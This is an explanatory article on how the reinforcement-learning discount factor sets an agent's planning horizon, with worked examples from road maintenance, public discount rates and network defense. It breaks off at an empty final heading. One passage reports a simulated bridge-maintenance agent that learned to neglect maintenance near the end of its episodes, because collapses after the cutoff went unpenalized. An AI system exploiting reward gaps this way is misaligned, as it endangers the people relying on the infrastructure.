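# Choosing the discount factor in reinforcement learning: how far ahead an agent learns to care

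## What the discount factor does

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trial and error. The program, or agent, takes an action in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward in total. Researchers have trained agents this way to play arcade games, move simulated robots and adjust the fuel pressure of a simulated rocket engine. In all these problems, the agent makes a sequence of decisions, and early decisions affect what later ones can achieve.

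An agent often has to compare rewards that arrive at different times. Putting off a repair, for example, saves money this year but may cost much more in ten years. The discount factor, usually written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts for 9 if it comes one step later, 8.1 after two steps, and about 0.05 after fifty. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and with γ = 1, delay makes no difference.

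The designer normally sets γ before training, often to a default such as 0.99. The choice determines which consequences of an action can influence what the agent learns. If γ is too low, the agent is myopic and counts only the immediate reward or the rewards a few steps ahead. Setting γ too high may make learning slow or unstable, and the agent may end up worse at the task than a more short-sighted one.

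### Rewards, returns and values

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a function that gives the reward for taking an action in a state, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action. A state must contain everything about the present that affects what happens next. For a road agency, the state could be the condition of every stretch of road, the actions could be to repair a stretch or leave it, and the reward could be the negative of the money spent. Some tasks are divided into episodes, which have a definite end, like a single game of chess, while others go on indefinitely.

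A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. Comparing two policies requires a single number for a whole stream of rewards, and that number is the return, the sum of future rewards, each weighted by γ to the power of its delay:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Most environments are partly random, so the agent tries to maximize the expected return. The value function gives the expected return from a state, or from an action in a state, under a given policy. The optimal policy is the one with the highest value.

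Everything after the first term of the return is simply γ times the return counted from the next step. Taking expectations on both sides gives the Bellman equation:

value of a state = expected reward now + γ × expected value of the next state

Many learning algorithms repeatedly adjust their estimates to fit this equation. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate for the state the agent just left slightly towards the reward received plus γ times its estimate for the state the agent reached. The effect of a distant reward therefore passes backwards through the estimates one step at a time, and is multiplied by γ at each step.

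One reason to keep γ below 1 is that an endless stream of rewards otherwise has an infinite sum, and an agent cannot choose between two options by comparing infinite sums. With γ below 1, a constant reward R at every step adds up to R/(1−γ), as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) illustrates a problem with averaging rewards instead of discounting them. In its example, an agent can claim a single prize at any step, and the prize is worth (k−1)/k in step k, so it starts at 0 and rises towards 1. An agent with an endless future and no discounting always does better by waiting one more step, so it never claims the prize. Discounting reduces the value of later rewards, so waiting eventually stops being worthwhile. At γ = 0.9 the best time to claim is step 4, for a prize of 0.75, and at γ = 0.999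 it is step 32, for a prize of about 0.97. This difficulty does not arise when the task has a known last step, so the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) allows γ = 1 in that case.

A constant γ also keeps plans consistent. The relative weight of two future rewards depends only on the time between them, so the plan that is best today is still best tomorrow if nothing unexpected happens. Other discount schedules can lack this property. People seem to discount a day's delay more heavily when it starts now than when it starts in a year, and Hutter notes that an agent discounting this way can abandon its plan as the time to act approaches.

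### How far a given γ reaches

The discount factor γ is easier to interpret when converted into a number of steps. The most common conversion is the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted return of 1/(1−γ), the same total that an agent without discounting would get from a reward of 1 per step over the effective horizon and nothing afterward.

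The half-life is the delay at which a reward counts half as much as an immediate one, and it equals ln 2/(−ln γ). For constant discounting, Hutter gives both the half-life, which he calls the "effective horizon", and 1/(1−γ), which he calls the "quasi-horizon", so horizons from different papers are not always comparable. His remark that an agent with γ = 0.95 cannot plan further than about 10 to 20 steps ahead is consistent with both measures.

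*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a stricter measure, the ε-effective horizon, as the shortest delay after which at most a fraction ε of the total weight remains. For constant γ this is ln ε/ln γ, rounded up. The thesis also proves that if rewards stay within a fixed range, leaving out all rewards beyond this horizon changes the value of a policy by at most a fraction ε of the largest value possible.

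| γ | Effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) | Half-life | Delay after which 1% of the weight remains | Weight of a reward 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 6.6 steps | 44 steps | 0.00003 |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 13.5 steps | 90 steps | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 69 steps | 459 steps | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 693 steps | 4,603 steps | 0.90 |

When γ is close to 1, small changes in it have a large effect on the horizon, so it is more useful to compare values of 1−γ. Moving from 0.99 to 0.999 changes γ by less than one per cent but multiplies the horizon by ten, whereas moving from 0.5 to 0.6 only increases the horizon from 2 steps to 2.5.

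A far-sighted agent places more than a third of its total weight on rewards beyond its effective horizon, H = 1/(1−γ). Rewards from step H onwards carry a share γ^H of the total, which is 35% at γ = 0.9 and approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as γ nears 1. For γ in this range, the delay at which a reward's weight falls to 1% is more than four times as long as H.

A heavily discounted reward can still determine the optimal policy if the alternatives are worth even less. At γ = 0.9, a reward 100 steps away has a weight of about 0.00003, so it must be about 38,000 times as large as an immediate reward to match it. But if every other course of action pays exactly zero, the optimal policy still pursues the distant reward. In practice, an agent learns its values from noisy samples, and errors far too small for the designer to notice are enough to hide a difference of that size. The horizon is best read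 as a rough guide to which trade-offs the agent will make and which differences it can realistically learn.

### A choice that reverses twice

Raising γ can switch an agent's preference from a quick gain to a later one and then back again. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) give a small example in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*. An agent chooses between two branches. The left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately and ends. The right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50. The agent prefers the right branch only at intermediate values of γ, because a low γ shrinks the 50 too much and a high γ lets the −50 cancel most of it.

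We can find the value of the right branch by applying the Bellman equation backwards from its last step. That step is worth −50. The step before it is worth 50 − 50γ, and the first is worth γ times that, or 50γ − 50γ². At γ = 0.2, the gain of 50 is discounted to 10 and the loss of 50 to 2, so the branch is worth 8 and the agent goes left. At γ = 0.5, they are discounted to 25 and 12.5, so the branch is worth 12.5 and the agent goes right. At γ = 0.9, they are discounted to 45 and 40.5, so the branch is worth only 4.5 and the agent goes left again.

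The best action changes at the problem's switching values, which are the solutions to 50γ − 50γ² = 10, γ ≈ 0.28 and γ ≈ 0.72. The right branch is better between these values, and the left branch is better outside them. This happens because the gain arrives one step before an equal loss, so the loss is discounted more. A very low γ leaves little of either, a moderate γ keeps a fair part of the gain and noticeably less of the loss, and a high γ keeps nearly all of both, so they almost cancel.

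Samiei and colleagues also describe a second, more intuitive fork. Its left branch again gives a reward of 10, and the values they list for the right branch match a reward of 200 four steps away, or 200γ⁴. As γ rises, the best action changes only once, from left to right at γ ≈ 0.47. In a finite problem, the best action always stops changing at some γ below 1, called the Blackwell discount factor, but it may change more than once before then.

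At the first fork, a designer who tried only γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.8 would see the same choice both times and might wrongly conclude that the decision does not depend on γ. An agent with γ = 0.5 would choose the path that leads to the loss. The same thing can happen in any decision with a benefit in the middle and a loss at the end.

### Steps and clock time

The discount factor sets an agent's horizon in steps, so we can't tell how far ahead the agent looks in time without also knowing how long a step lasts. *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an agent that acts every tenth of a second. With γ = 0.95, its horizon is 20 steps, or two seconds. For an agent that makes one decision a year, the same discount factor gives a horizon of twenty years.

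Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026), in *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control*, had to deal with this directly. They trained agents to control the injection pressure in a simulated rotating detonation engine, an engine in which detonation waves run around a ring-shaped chamber. They wanted to compare agents that acted at different intervals, from every 0.25 to every 8 units of simulated time. Under a fixed γ, the agents that acted rarely would have looked 32 times as far ahead as those that acted often, and the comparison would have mixed up two things. So they fixed a physical horizon T and derived γ from the length of a step Δt:

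γ = 1 − Δt/T, and so 1/(1−γ) = T/Δt

With T = 10 time units, this gives γ = 0.975 and a horizon of 40 steps for the shortest interval, and γ = 0.2 and a horizon of 1.25 steps for the longest, so both horizons cover ten units. Holme and colleagues report that this trained better than a fixed γ. They chose ten units because the chamber needs about that long to recover its fuel after a wave has passed, which matters for the slow transitions they wanted the agent to bring about. For a simpler controller that changed the pressure everywhere at once, and so acted more slowly on the engine, they used steps of 10 units and a horizon of 100 units, which gives γ = 0.9. On their estimate, a time unit is about 49 microseconds in a laboratory engine, so this longer horizon is about five thousandths of a second.

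*Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) uses a second conversion rule, which raises γ to a power. The discount factor for a step of length δt is γ^δt, and the reward per unit of time is multiplied by δt. A monthly γ of 0.99 becomes a yearly 0.99¹², or about 0.886. Under this rule, a reward at a given clock time has the same weight however finely the designer divides the time before it. The two rules agree when steps are short compared with the horizon. If the weight falls by a factor of e every ten time units, both give 0.975 for the shortest interval in the engine study, but for the longest the power rule gives 0.45 and the detonation-engine rule gives 0.2. The detonation-engine rule keeps 1/(1−γ) constant in clock time, while the power rule keeps the weights constant, and no rule can do both when steps are coarse.

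Tallec and colleagues also show that shortening the time step without adjusting γ shortens the agent's horizon. In clock time, the horizon is roughly δt/(1−γ), where δt is the step, so a robot that acts ten times as often looks only a tenth as far ahead. Adjusting γ can preserve the horizon, but the same stretch of time then contains more actions, and the agent has more trouble working out which of them led to the reward. Holme and colleagues describe this as a central difficulty in their problem. Tallec and colleagues prove a related result, that the effect of a single action on the value shrinks in proportion to the step, until estimation errors can change how the actions rank.

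### Two jobs for one number

Designers use γ for two purposes that can require different values, as the trouble with short steps suggests. The definitions don't make this conflict apparent.

The discount factor's first role is to define how much later rewards matter. A sum of money next year may be worth less than the same sum today. The task may also end before a later reward arrives, and *Reinforcement Learning* treats 1−γ as the chance that the interaction stops at the next step, a hazard rate. In such cases γ is part of the problem, like the reward function, and changing it changes the problem being solved. Even here, a fixed γ is less well justified than its wide use suggests. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) observes that researchers adopted it for practical reasons, and that nobody had established it as a general model of human preferences.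 He gives the example of a walker who can follow any of three parallel paths along a cliff, and can jump down to a lower path but never climb back. Some preferences over the routes seem reasonable, yet no fixed γ below 1 can reproduce them in a model with one state for each path.

The second purpose of the discount factor is to make learning tractable. Each time an algorithm applies the Bellman equation to all its estimates at once, the largest error shrinks to at most γ times its previous size. Guaranteeing that the error falls to 1% of its starting size therefore takes 44 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 4,603 at γ = 0.999 (fourth column of the table above). Using neural networks to approximate the values also makes learning less stable. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) holds that γ should ideally come from the task, but reports that deep reinforcement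 learning is generally observed to be markedly more stable with a lower γ than with γ = 1, even when the objective involves no discounting. The thesis acknowledges that this makes it less clear what kind of parameter γ is.

Some researchers use separate symbols for the discount factor's different roles. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) treats one discount factor as a fixed part of the environment and computes a second, "subjective" one, which is the lowest γ at which a given reward function still leads to the desired policy. Agents learned reliably fast from reward functions with a low subjective discount. This suggests that some of the difficulty blamed on a task's length may come from how the designer spread out the rewards.

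A more widely useful distinction is between the training discount factor, the γ the agent learns with, and the evaluation discount factor, the γ used to judge the result. The two usually differ. On the standard Atari benchmark, researchers train with γ below 1 but report the undiscounted sum of rewards, which amounts to an evaluation discount factor of 1. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, points out that a policy is optimal only relative to some γ, so if the same algorithm is run with two discount factors, it is unclear which optimal policy is better until an evaluation discount factor is chosen. He recommends that papers report both the training and evaluation values. Similarly, for simulated robots, *Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* (2021) gives 0.99 as the most common training setting, while the objective of interest in most applications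 is the undiscounted total. To approximate that total over an episode of T steps, γ should be at least 1 − 1/T, which is 0.999 for an episode of 1,000 steps.

The fork shows how much the gap can matter. An agent trained with γ = 0.5 learns to go right. Its return under γ = 1 is 0, when it could have been 10. More training won't help, because going right is already the optimal policy for γ = 0.5.

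That is a reason to train with the evaluation discount factor, but in experiments agents often do better when trained with a different one. Samiei and colleagues had agents gather 40 rewards scattered over a grid, tried ten discount factors from 0.5 to 1, and judged the agents mainly by the total reward they collected. The best training γ was 0.938, a horizon of 16 steps, when the rewards lay in tight clusters, and 0.969, or 32 steps, when they were more widely spread. A γ of 1, which matches how the agents were judged, was not the best in either setting. The world was small and the agent stored its values in a table, so the result can't be due to the quirks of neural networks.

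*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) found that the best discount factor depended on how performance was measured. It studied a neural network that learned to adjust a search algorithm's settings while the search was running. By expected running time, the most robust choices on three of four problem sizes were γ = 0.9998 and γ = 1, both with a rescaled reward. By performance over the whole course of learning, the default of 0.99 with a different reward function did best. Higher values helped the agent cope with long searches but made its learning less steady.

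How far γ can be lowered to ease learning depends on the task. If the only reward comes at the end of a long path, a low γ removes the signal the agent is supposed to learn from, and *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) rules out lowering γ for such tasks. In other tasks, the best γ seems to change during training. *Q(γ_H)* (2026) mixes several horizons and gained most on problems such as MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Short horizons kept early learning stable there, and the agent needed longer ones to connect the first swing with reaching the top. Mixing added little where a single γ already worked well.

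A poorly chosen γ can thus cause two problems that need different remedies. If the training γ is too low for what the evaluator values, the agent learns the wrong policy, and more data only brings it closer to that policy. A γ that is too high for the data and algorithm instead leaves the agent with a poor approximation of the right policy, which more data or a better algorithm may improve.

### A rule of thumb

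A common rule of thumb is to set γ near 1 for structural decisions, whose effects last, and lower for security decisions, where threats compound. The reasoning is that an agent will pay for a new road surface only if it counts the later benefits, whereas the defender of a computer network should focus on the present because an intruder gets harder to remove with every hour.

No published study appears to establish the two halves of the rule together, and there is reason to doubt the second. A compounding threat does most of its damage late, and a lower γ gives late damage less weight. Lowering γ could therefore make an agent less willing to give up reward now for a defence that helps later, which is the opposite of what the rule intends. The first half looks safer, but "lasting" is a matter of degree, since even a road surface wears out.

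The rule also doesn't specify how long a step lasts. With a γ of 0.9, the horizon is ten years for an agency that inspects its roads annually and ten seconds for a program that checks network traffic every second. These horizons differ by a factor of about thirty million even though γ is the same, so both must be converted to the same unit of time before comparing a structural problem with a security problem.

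## Maintaining roads over twenty years

Road maintenance is a good test of the first half of the rule, that decisions with lasting effects need a γ near 1. The minimum γ depends on what the work costs, how much it saves each year and how quickly the saving fades.

### When a lasting benefit pays

Suppose that better drainage under a road costs c now and saves b every year from next year on, forever. The discounted savings are γb + γ²b + γ³b + …, which add up to bγ/(1−γ). The work pays if this sum exceeds c, and rearranging gives the condition

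γ > c/(b + c)

If the drainage costs 30 and saves 1 a year, the savings are worth 19 at γ = 0.95 and 99 at γ = 0.99, so only an agent with the higher γ should accept the work. Accepting and refusing are equally good at γ = 30/31, or about 0.968.

The effective horizon at that γ is 31 years, one year more than the 30 years the savings take to cover the cost. The horizon has to exceed the payback time by one step for any permanent benefit. Drainage that cost only 3 and saved the same amount would be worth building at any γ above 0.75, although its effects last just as long. A permanent effect therefore requires a γ near 1 only if the work also takes a long time to pay for itself.

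Real improvements wear out, so suppose the saving shrinks by 5% a year. Its persistence, the fraction that survives each step, is then p = 0.95, and the savings add up to bγ/(1−pγ). Even at γ = 1 they total only 20, so the drainage doesn't recover its cost of 30 at any discount factor.

| Persistence | Value at γ = 0.95 | Value at γ = 0.99 | Value at γ = 1 | Switching value for a cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
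| 1 (permanent) | 19 | 99 | unlimited | 0.968 |
| 0.99 | 16.0 | 49.7 | 100 | 0.977 |
| 0.98 | 13.8 | 33.2 | 50 | 0.987 |
| 0.95 | 9.7 | 16.6 | 20 | none |

If the saving fades, the condition becomes γ > c/(b + pc). A γ below 1 can satisfy it only if p is greater than 1 − b/c, which is about 0.967 here. Moving γ from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies the value of a permanent saving by five, but that of a saving that fades by 5% a year by only 1.7. A designer who sets γ to 0.99 because a decision is "structural" may therefore change very little, because most of the benefit has gone before the higher γ makes much difference. A decision calls for a γ near 1 when its payback is slow and its benefit is highly persistent.

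Some repairs do nothing except delay a reconstruction. Suppose that spending 20 now delays a reconstruction costing 150 from year 10 to year 20. The delay is worth 150(γ¹⁰ − γ²⁰), which is about 14 at γ = 0.8, 34 at γ = 0.9 and 13 at γ = 0.99. The repair pays only if γ lies between about 0.83 and 0.98. As γ rises, the choice reverses twice, as it did at the first fork, because here too a gain comes before an equal loss. If the repair also delays every later reconstruction, the saving recurs, and the repair may be worthwhile even when γ is near 1.

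### A plan for 68,800 stretches of road

A real agency has to choose among thousands of such repairs with a limited budget. Fard and Yuan (2025), in *Multi-Year Maintenance Planning for Large-Scale Infrastructure Systems*, trained an agent to plan 20 years of work on a metropolitan network of 68,800 road segments, with a budget of $200 million a year. They scored each segment's condition on a scale up to 10. Each year the agent could leave a segment alone, rehabilitate it or reconstruct it. Rehabilitation cost $20 to $40 per square metre and added at most 2.5 points, and less on a badly worn road. Reconstruction cost $150 to $200 per square metre and restored the road to 10. One year's budget could rehabilitate between 8% and 17% of the network's area, or reconstruct about 2% of it.

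The shared budget makes the problem hard because money spent on one segment is unavailable for another. With three choices per segment, there are 3 to the power of 68,800 possible plans for a single year, ignoring the budget. Fard and Yuan avoided searching through them by treating each segment as a separate small problem. They used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network learns the expected return of each action in each state. A single network, shared by all the segments, estimated the value of each action from the segment's condition, rate of wear and repair costs, together with the year, the remaining budget and the state of the whole road network. The program then took the highest-valued action for each segment and funded these actions in order of estimated value until the money ran out.

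The learned plan gave an average condition of 5.62 over the 20 years and 5.86 at the end. The main comparison was progressive linear programming, which chooses each year's work to maximize the next year's condition. It scored 5.46 and 5.58. A policy of always repairing the worst roads first scored 4.55 and 4.00 because nearly all the budget went to reconstruction.

The learned plan was behind linear programming for the first four years. It favoured rehabilitation during the first ten years and moved part of the budget to reconstruction later. Fard and Yuan also tried using the learned plan for the first year only and linear programming for the other 19. This combination still did better in the long run than linear programming alone.

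They then repeated the experiment with six discount factors. Each step was a year, so the effective horizons ran from about one year to the full length of the plan.

| γ | Effective horizon | Weight of a reward 10 years away | Effect on the network's condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | none, so the plan's 20 years set the limit | 1 | Slower early gains, higher condition at the end |
| 0.9 | 10 years | 0.35 | Slower early gains, higher condition at the end |
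| 0.7 | 3.3 years | 0.03 | Ahead of linear programming by the end |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 0.001 | Ahead of linear programming by the end |
| 0.3 | 1.4 years | 0.000006 | Faster early gains that tapered off |
| 0.1 | 1.1 years | 0.0000000001 | Faster early gains that tapered off |

All six versions eventually overtook linear programming. Fard and Yuan compare them by the shape of their curves and single out the two highest and two lowest values of γ, so the sweep shows the direction of the effect more clearly than its size. They suggest that an agency could use γ to choose between quick improvements and a better network later.

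### What the reward does to the sweep

Surprisingly, the agent with γ = 0.1 still produced better roads than linear programming, although it gives next year only a tenth of this year's weight and is therefore nearly as short-sighted. Fard and Yuan attribute the advantage of all six versions to long-term planning, but an agent with γ = 0.1 does very little of it. Their definition of the reward is a likelier explanation.

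The reward for working on a segment was the improvement in its condition compared with doing nothing, divided by the cost per square metre. The agent received this reward once, in the year of the work, and received zero for a segment left alone. In the drainage example, a myopic agent doesn't pay because the savings come later. Here the agent receives the whole benefit immediately, so it would repair roads even at γ = 0. The sweep therefore can't show how high γ must be before an agent maintains a road at all.

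Dividing by cost also steers the agent towards cheap work. For a minor road in condition 5, rehabilitation adds about 1.3 points for $20, or 0.066 points per dollar, while reconstruction adds 5 points for $150, or 0.033 per dollar. If we ignore the year's wear, reconstruction adds more per dollar only once the road's condition has fallen below about 3.4. An agent with no foresight would therefore often choose rehabilitation first and reconstruction later, the pattern that Fard and Yuan attribute to planning ahead.

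The local reward also ignores how long an improvement lasts. A one-point improvement earns the same reward whether it lasts twenty years or five. Raising γ doesn't fully correct this, because a road that wears out quickly can soon be improved again for more reward. At γ = 1, the return adds up improvements per dollar, which doesn't measure how many years the roads stay in good condition. Fard and Yuan point out that a return computed from the condition itself, with γ = 1, would equal their original objective. They gave up that match to get values they can compare across segments of different cost.

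A second, network-wide reward counts the condition of the roads every year. It trains the part of the system that guides exploration, but the final ranking of projects uses the local values. A cleaner test of γ would reward each segment for its condition every year, keep the budget and the roads the same, and repeat the sweep. Low values of γ would probably do much worse then, because most of the benefit would come later.

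### The end of the plan

Even at γ = 1, an agent gives no weight to anything that happens after the plan ends, which in Fard and Yuan's training was year 20. No value of γ can therefore make slow-paying work attractive near the end. For example, drainage that saves 1 a year forever is worth at most 20 if the agency installs it at the start, and at most 5 if it waits until year 15.

Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, looked for this effect in a simulated network of three bridges. The agent trained with γ = 0.99 on 20-year episodes. It earned a reward each year that all three bridges stood, reduced by its maintenance spending. Gross used a model checker, which computes exact probabilities for a policy instead of estimating them from sample runs. Under the learned policy, the chance that a bridge failed within the 20 years was 3.55%, although the best possible policy had no failures.

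Gross then changed the date in the agent's input so that it was always in years 16 to 19. The probability of failure rose to about 7.5%. Gross concludes that the agent had learned to spend less on maintenance towards the end, because it received no penalty for a collapse after year 20. Discounting can't be the main cause, since a reward 20 years away still has 82% of its full weight at γ = 0.99.

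The false date may account for part of the increase, because it gave the agent combinations of year and bridge condition that it had rarely seen in training. The bridges were simulated, and the results come from a single training run. Still, the reward does give the agent an incentive to neglect the bridges, and its behaviour is consistent with that incentive.

One remedy is to account for what would happen after the simulation stops. In *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026) cut off each training episode after 50 steps but added the agent's own estimate of the value still to come. If that estimate is accurate, an agent gains nothing by letting a structure decay just before the cut-off.

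### A short horizon for fast-wearing parts

Bhustali and colleagues used γ = 0.8, far lower than the values in the other maintenance studies. This gives an effective horizon of five steps and makes a permanent saving worth only four times its amount per step. An agent with this discount factor would reject the drainage project, which costs 30 times its yearly saving.

They were studying a different question: how much performance suffers when separate agents each look after one component and see only that component's condition. To measure the loss, they needed a near-optimal policy for comparison, which they could compute only for a small system. Treating the problem as endless and discounted helped because the state didn't have to include the date. Discounting also justified stopping after 50 steps, when a reward's weight has fallen to about 0.00001.

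The horizon is less extreme relative to the components' short lifetimes. In each step, an undamaged component had an 18% to 28% chance of major damage, and a badly damaged one had a 13% to 22% chance of failing. Without repairs, a component would last 8 to 13 steps on average. A system failure cost 750 and a repair cost 30 to 90, so even an agent with a horizon of five steps had good reason to make repairs. In the version where one working component was enough to keep the system running, one of the learned policies repaired two components every five steps and let the two most expensive ones fail.

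Suppose, however, that a designer copied γ = 0.8 into a model of a bridge with one decision a year. A cost 20 years away would have about 1% of its full weight, and having to replace the bridge after 50 years would have practically no effect on how the agent maintained it. If each step stood for five years instead, the same γ would equal about 0.956 a year, and the components would last roughly 40 to 65 years, which is plausible for infrastructure.

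The comparison between algorithms holds at this γ, since Bhustali and colleagues scored them all the same way. The average loss from separate control grew from 0.3% when the system needed all four components to 10.3% when it needed only one. It is unknown whether the loss would be as large with a longer horizon, and these results are no reason to prefer 0.8 for assets that last decades.

### From public discount rates to γ

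Governments usually express the weight they give to a road's later benefits as a yearly discount rate. A rate r corresponds to γ = 1/(1 + r) when one step is a year. In the United Kingdom, HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* sets the standard rate at 3.5% after inflation. This gives γ = 0.966 and an effective horizon of just under 30 years.

Engineers use similar discount factors. In *Deep reinforcement learning driven inspection and maintenance planning under incomplete information*, Andriotis and Papakonstantinou (2020) give 0.93 to 0.98 as the typical range for civil engineering, which corresponds to yearly rates between about 7.5% and 2%. They used 0.975 for a system of ten components over 50 years. This range lies between the two highest values in Fard and Yuan's sweep, 0.9 and 1.0, and the other four values correspond to yearly rates of 43% or more. An agency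 that follows an official discount rate would learn more from comparing 0.93, 0.96 and 0.98 than from that sweep.

Many decisions are the same for every γ in the engineers' range. A permanent improvement that recovers its cost within 13 years is worth making even at γ = 0.93, and one that takes more than 49 years isn't worth making even at 0.98. The choice of γ affects only projects between those limits.

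That may be why *Markov Decision Process Approximation Methods for Water Distribution Network Inspection and Maintenance* (2026), a case study of the U.S. Virgin Islands, found that changing γ for one representative pipe altered the expected cost but not the structure of the optimal policy. Raising the relative cost of maintenance did change the policy, with repairs postponed or dropped. The pipe's switching values probably lay outside the range of γ that the study tried, but one pipe isn't enough to show how common this is.

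The drainage project falls between the two limits, and whether it passes depends on small details of the appraisal. At a constant rate r, a permanent saving of 1 a year is worth 1/r, which is 28.6 at 3.5%, just short of the cost of 30. But according to HM Treasury, the British rate falls to 3.0% for years 31 to 75 and to 2.5% after that, and appraisals stop at 125 years. Under these rules, the value is 29.8, so the project still fails. Without the 125-year cutoff, the value would be 30.9 and the project would pass.

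A single γ can't reproduce a falling rate like this one. That makes no difference for a 20-year road plan, because γ = 0.966 matches the official rate for the first 30 years. It matters when the agent has to put a value on the condition of the roads after the plan ends.

### Discounting money but not safety

The British rate combines several reasons for discounting, not all of which apply to safety. *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* divides the current 3.5% into 0.5% for preferring benefits sooner, 2% for expected growth in consumption per person and 1% for the risk of catastrophe. It is part of an independent review led by the economists Mark Freeman and Ben Groom. The Treasury set up the review to check that government takes "a fair view of the long-term benefits" of major investments.

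The largest part of the rate, growth, applies to money. If people are richer in 30 years, an extra pound will mean less to them than it does to people now. Their wealth doesn't give us a similar reason to care less about whether a bridge kills them. Leaving out the growth term would reduce the rate to 1.5%, or γ = 0.985.

The catastrophe term is harder to drop because it works as a hazard rate. If a disaster destroys the bridge, later safety work on it protects nobody. The remaining 0.5% is a judgement about time itself, and for very long projects British appraisers also run the calculation without it. The British system already discounts health at its own rate. These arguments support a lower rate for safety, but a rate of zero would require rejecting both the catastrophe term and the 0.5% as well.

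Andriotis and Papakonstantinou show how an agent can discount costs without discounting the risk of failure. The agent minimizes discounted costs, and a separate constraint limits the probability that the system fails at any time during its life. They set γ = 1 in that constraint, so a failure in year 50 counts as much as one today. At γ = 0.975, it would count for 28% as much. With that discounting, a 3% chance of failure in year 50 would count for slightly less than a 1% chance today.

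In their experiments, they instead limited the expected discounted losses from damage. Tighter limits led to more maintenance and a higher total cost, while limits looser than 2.75 times the cost of rebuilding the system made practically no difference. The results show that an agent can learn under a limit on risk, but the experiments didn't test the undiscounted version.

Using two discount factors can also create a reason to wait. Suppose a safety programme would save one life for $1 million whether the agency runs it this year or next. If the agency discounts money at γ = 0.975 and doesn't discount lives, waiting a year lowers the programme's discounted cost by 2.5% and saves just as many people. The same comparison holds next year, so the agency never spends the money, much like the agent in Hutter's example that never claims its prize. A limit on the probability of failure over a fixed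 lifetime removes much of the reason to wait, because each year without the repair adds to that probability. The agency still has to decide what happens after that lifetime, since a 50-year limit gives an agent no reason to keep the bridge safe in year 51.

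## Defending a network against a spreading intruder

An intruder in a computer network does more harm the longer it stays, whereas a road improvement loses value as the road wears. From one machine, the intruder can reach others that outsiders can't connect to directly, so each infection makes further ones possible. The defender's current choice therefore affects what it faces next, unlike the choice of a program that only labels single files as ransomware or harmless. The rule of thumb recommends a lower γ for compounding threats like this one.

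### The case for a lower γ

One good reason to lower γ is that the situation may end. Suppose that at each step there is a probability h that the company retires the network or the intruder loses interest, after which later rewards no longer count. A reward t steps away then arrives with probability (1−h)^t, so its weight is γ^t(1−h)^t, and the agent should use γ(1−h) in place of γ. With γ = 0.99 and h = 0.04, this gives about 0.95, and the effective horizon falls from 100 steps to about 20. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) shows that this equivalence between a chance of ending and a lower discount factor holds under every policy.

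Another argument comes from the growth of losses. If the loss is 1 now and grows by a factor g per step, the discounted total is 1 + γg + (γg)² + …, which equals 1/(1−γg) if γg is below 1 and is infinite otherwise. If losses grow by 3% per step (g = 1.03), the total is about 47 at γ = 0.95, but infinite at γ = 0.99 because each term is larger than the one before it. The total is finite only if γ is below 1/1.03, or about 0.971. This is the same formula as for a fading road benefit, but with a persistence greater than 1.

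Attackers can also study the defender's strategy during the attack and adjust their own, as *Strategic Learning for Active, Adaptive, and Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) describes. A prediction of what such an attacker will do 100 steps later may be little better than a guess, and a lower γ gives that prediction less weight. Errors in a learned model of the environment can favour a short horizon for a similar reason.

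### Containment now or damage later

A small example shows how compounding damage affects the choice of γ. Isolating an infected machine brings an immediate penalty of 10, because people can't work on it. If the defender does nothing, the penalties over the next six steps are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, for a total of 63, and then the damage stops.

For comparison, the table also shows the same total damage spread evenly, at 10.5 per step, and in reverse order, from 32 down to 1.

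| γ | Growing damage | Even damage | Shrinking damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.8 | 21 | 31 | 42 |
| 0.95 | 49 | 53 | 57 |
| 0.99 | 60 | 61 | 62 |
| Switching value for a cost of 10 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.27 |

An agent with γ = 0.5 counts 63 units of growing damage as only 3, so it leaves the intruder alone. It would act to prevent the same total damage if most of it came early. Compounding moves the damage later and raises the γ that the agent needs in order to act from 0.27 or 0.49 to 0.68, the opposite of what the rule of thumb predicts. Agents with γ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99 both choose to act, by a wide margin. With γ = 0.99, ignoring the intruder would become the better option only if the intruder had at least a 31% chance of leaving at each step.

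The example so far lets the defender contain the intruder only now or never, but a real defender can also wait. If containment still costs 10 after the first damage has occurred, waiting one step has a total discounted cost of 11γ, which is less than 10 whenever γ is below about 0.91. An agent with γ = 0.8 does best by waiting two steps, taking damage of 1 and then 2 before containing the intruder, for a discounted cost of 8.5. Without discounting, this delay raises the total cost from 10 to 13.

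A moderately low γ can produce a defender that always plans to contain the intruder but acts late. If containment becomes harder as the intruder spreads, waiting is less attractive, and a lower γ is enough to make the defender act promptly.

### Where the growth stops

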